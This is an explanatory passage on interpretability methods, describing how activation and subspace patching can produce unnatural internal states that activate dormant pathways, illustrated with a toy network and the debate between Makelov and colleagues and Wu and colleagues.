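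Freezing can make the mixture less natural. Suppose a sender writes x along one direction of the residual stream, and a head between the sender and the receiver always writes −x along the same direction. The sum is zero on every input, so a receiver that reads this direction gets no information from it. If a researcher patches the sender's edge and freezes the head in between, the cancellation fails and the receiver may respond strongly. The response correctly reflects the model's weights, but the sender never influences the receiver this way on ordinary text. The effect disappears if the head in between can respond to the patch.

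The best-known debate about such states concerns subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along one direction. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that it can appear to locate information in a direction that the model doesn't use. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

| Hidden value | Formula | Weight in the output | With x = 0 | With x = 1 | With x = 0, after the patch |
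|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | always 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is a dormant pathway, because it would affect the output if it changed but is the same for every x. The patch replaces the activation's component along the direction that weights the first two values equally. The first value differs by 1 between the two inputs, so the patch moves both values by 0.5. The change in the second value adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the output, which becomes exactly what it would be for x = 1, even though the patch leaves the third value unchanged.

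Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the name task. Patching one direction in an MLP's hidden layer strongly changed the answer, but patching the whole layer had little effect. This mismatch is a warning sign because patching the whole layer should also transfer any information the direction carries.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on methods that search for such directions, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since intuitively correct explanations can also meet it. They also argued that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network shows that a successful subspace patch can mislead, so the disagreement is about how often this happens.

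Patching whole heads or attention patterns avoids this problem because the inserted value is one the component produced on some input. It can still activate a normally inactive pathway in a later component, as in the example with the cancelling head. In 2026, Satchel Grant and colleagues drew a distinction that applies to all these methods. A patched state that differs from natural ones is harmless if it differs only in directions that later layers ignore, but it can give misleading results if it activates normally inactive pathways.
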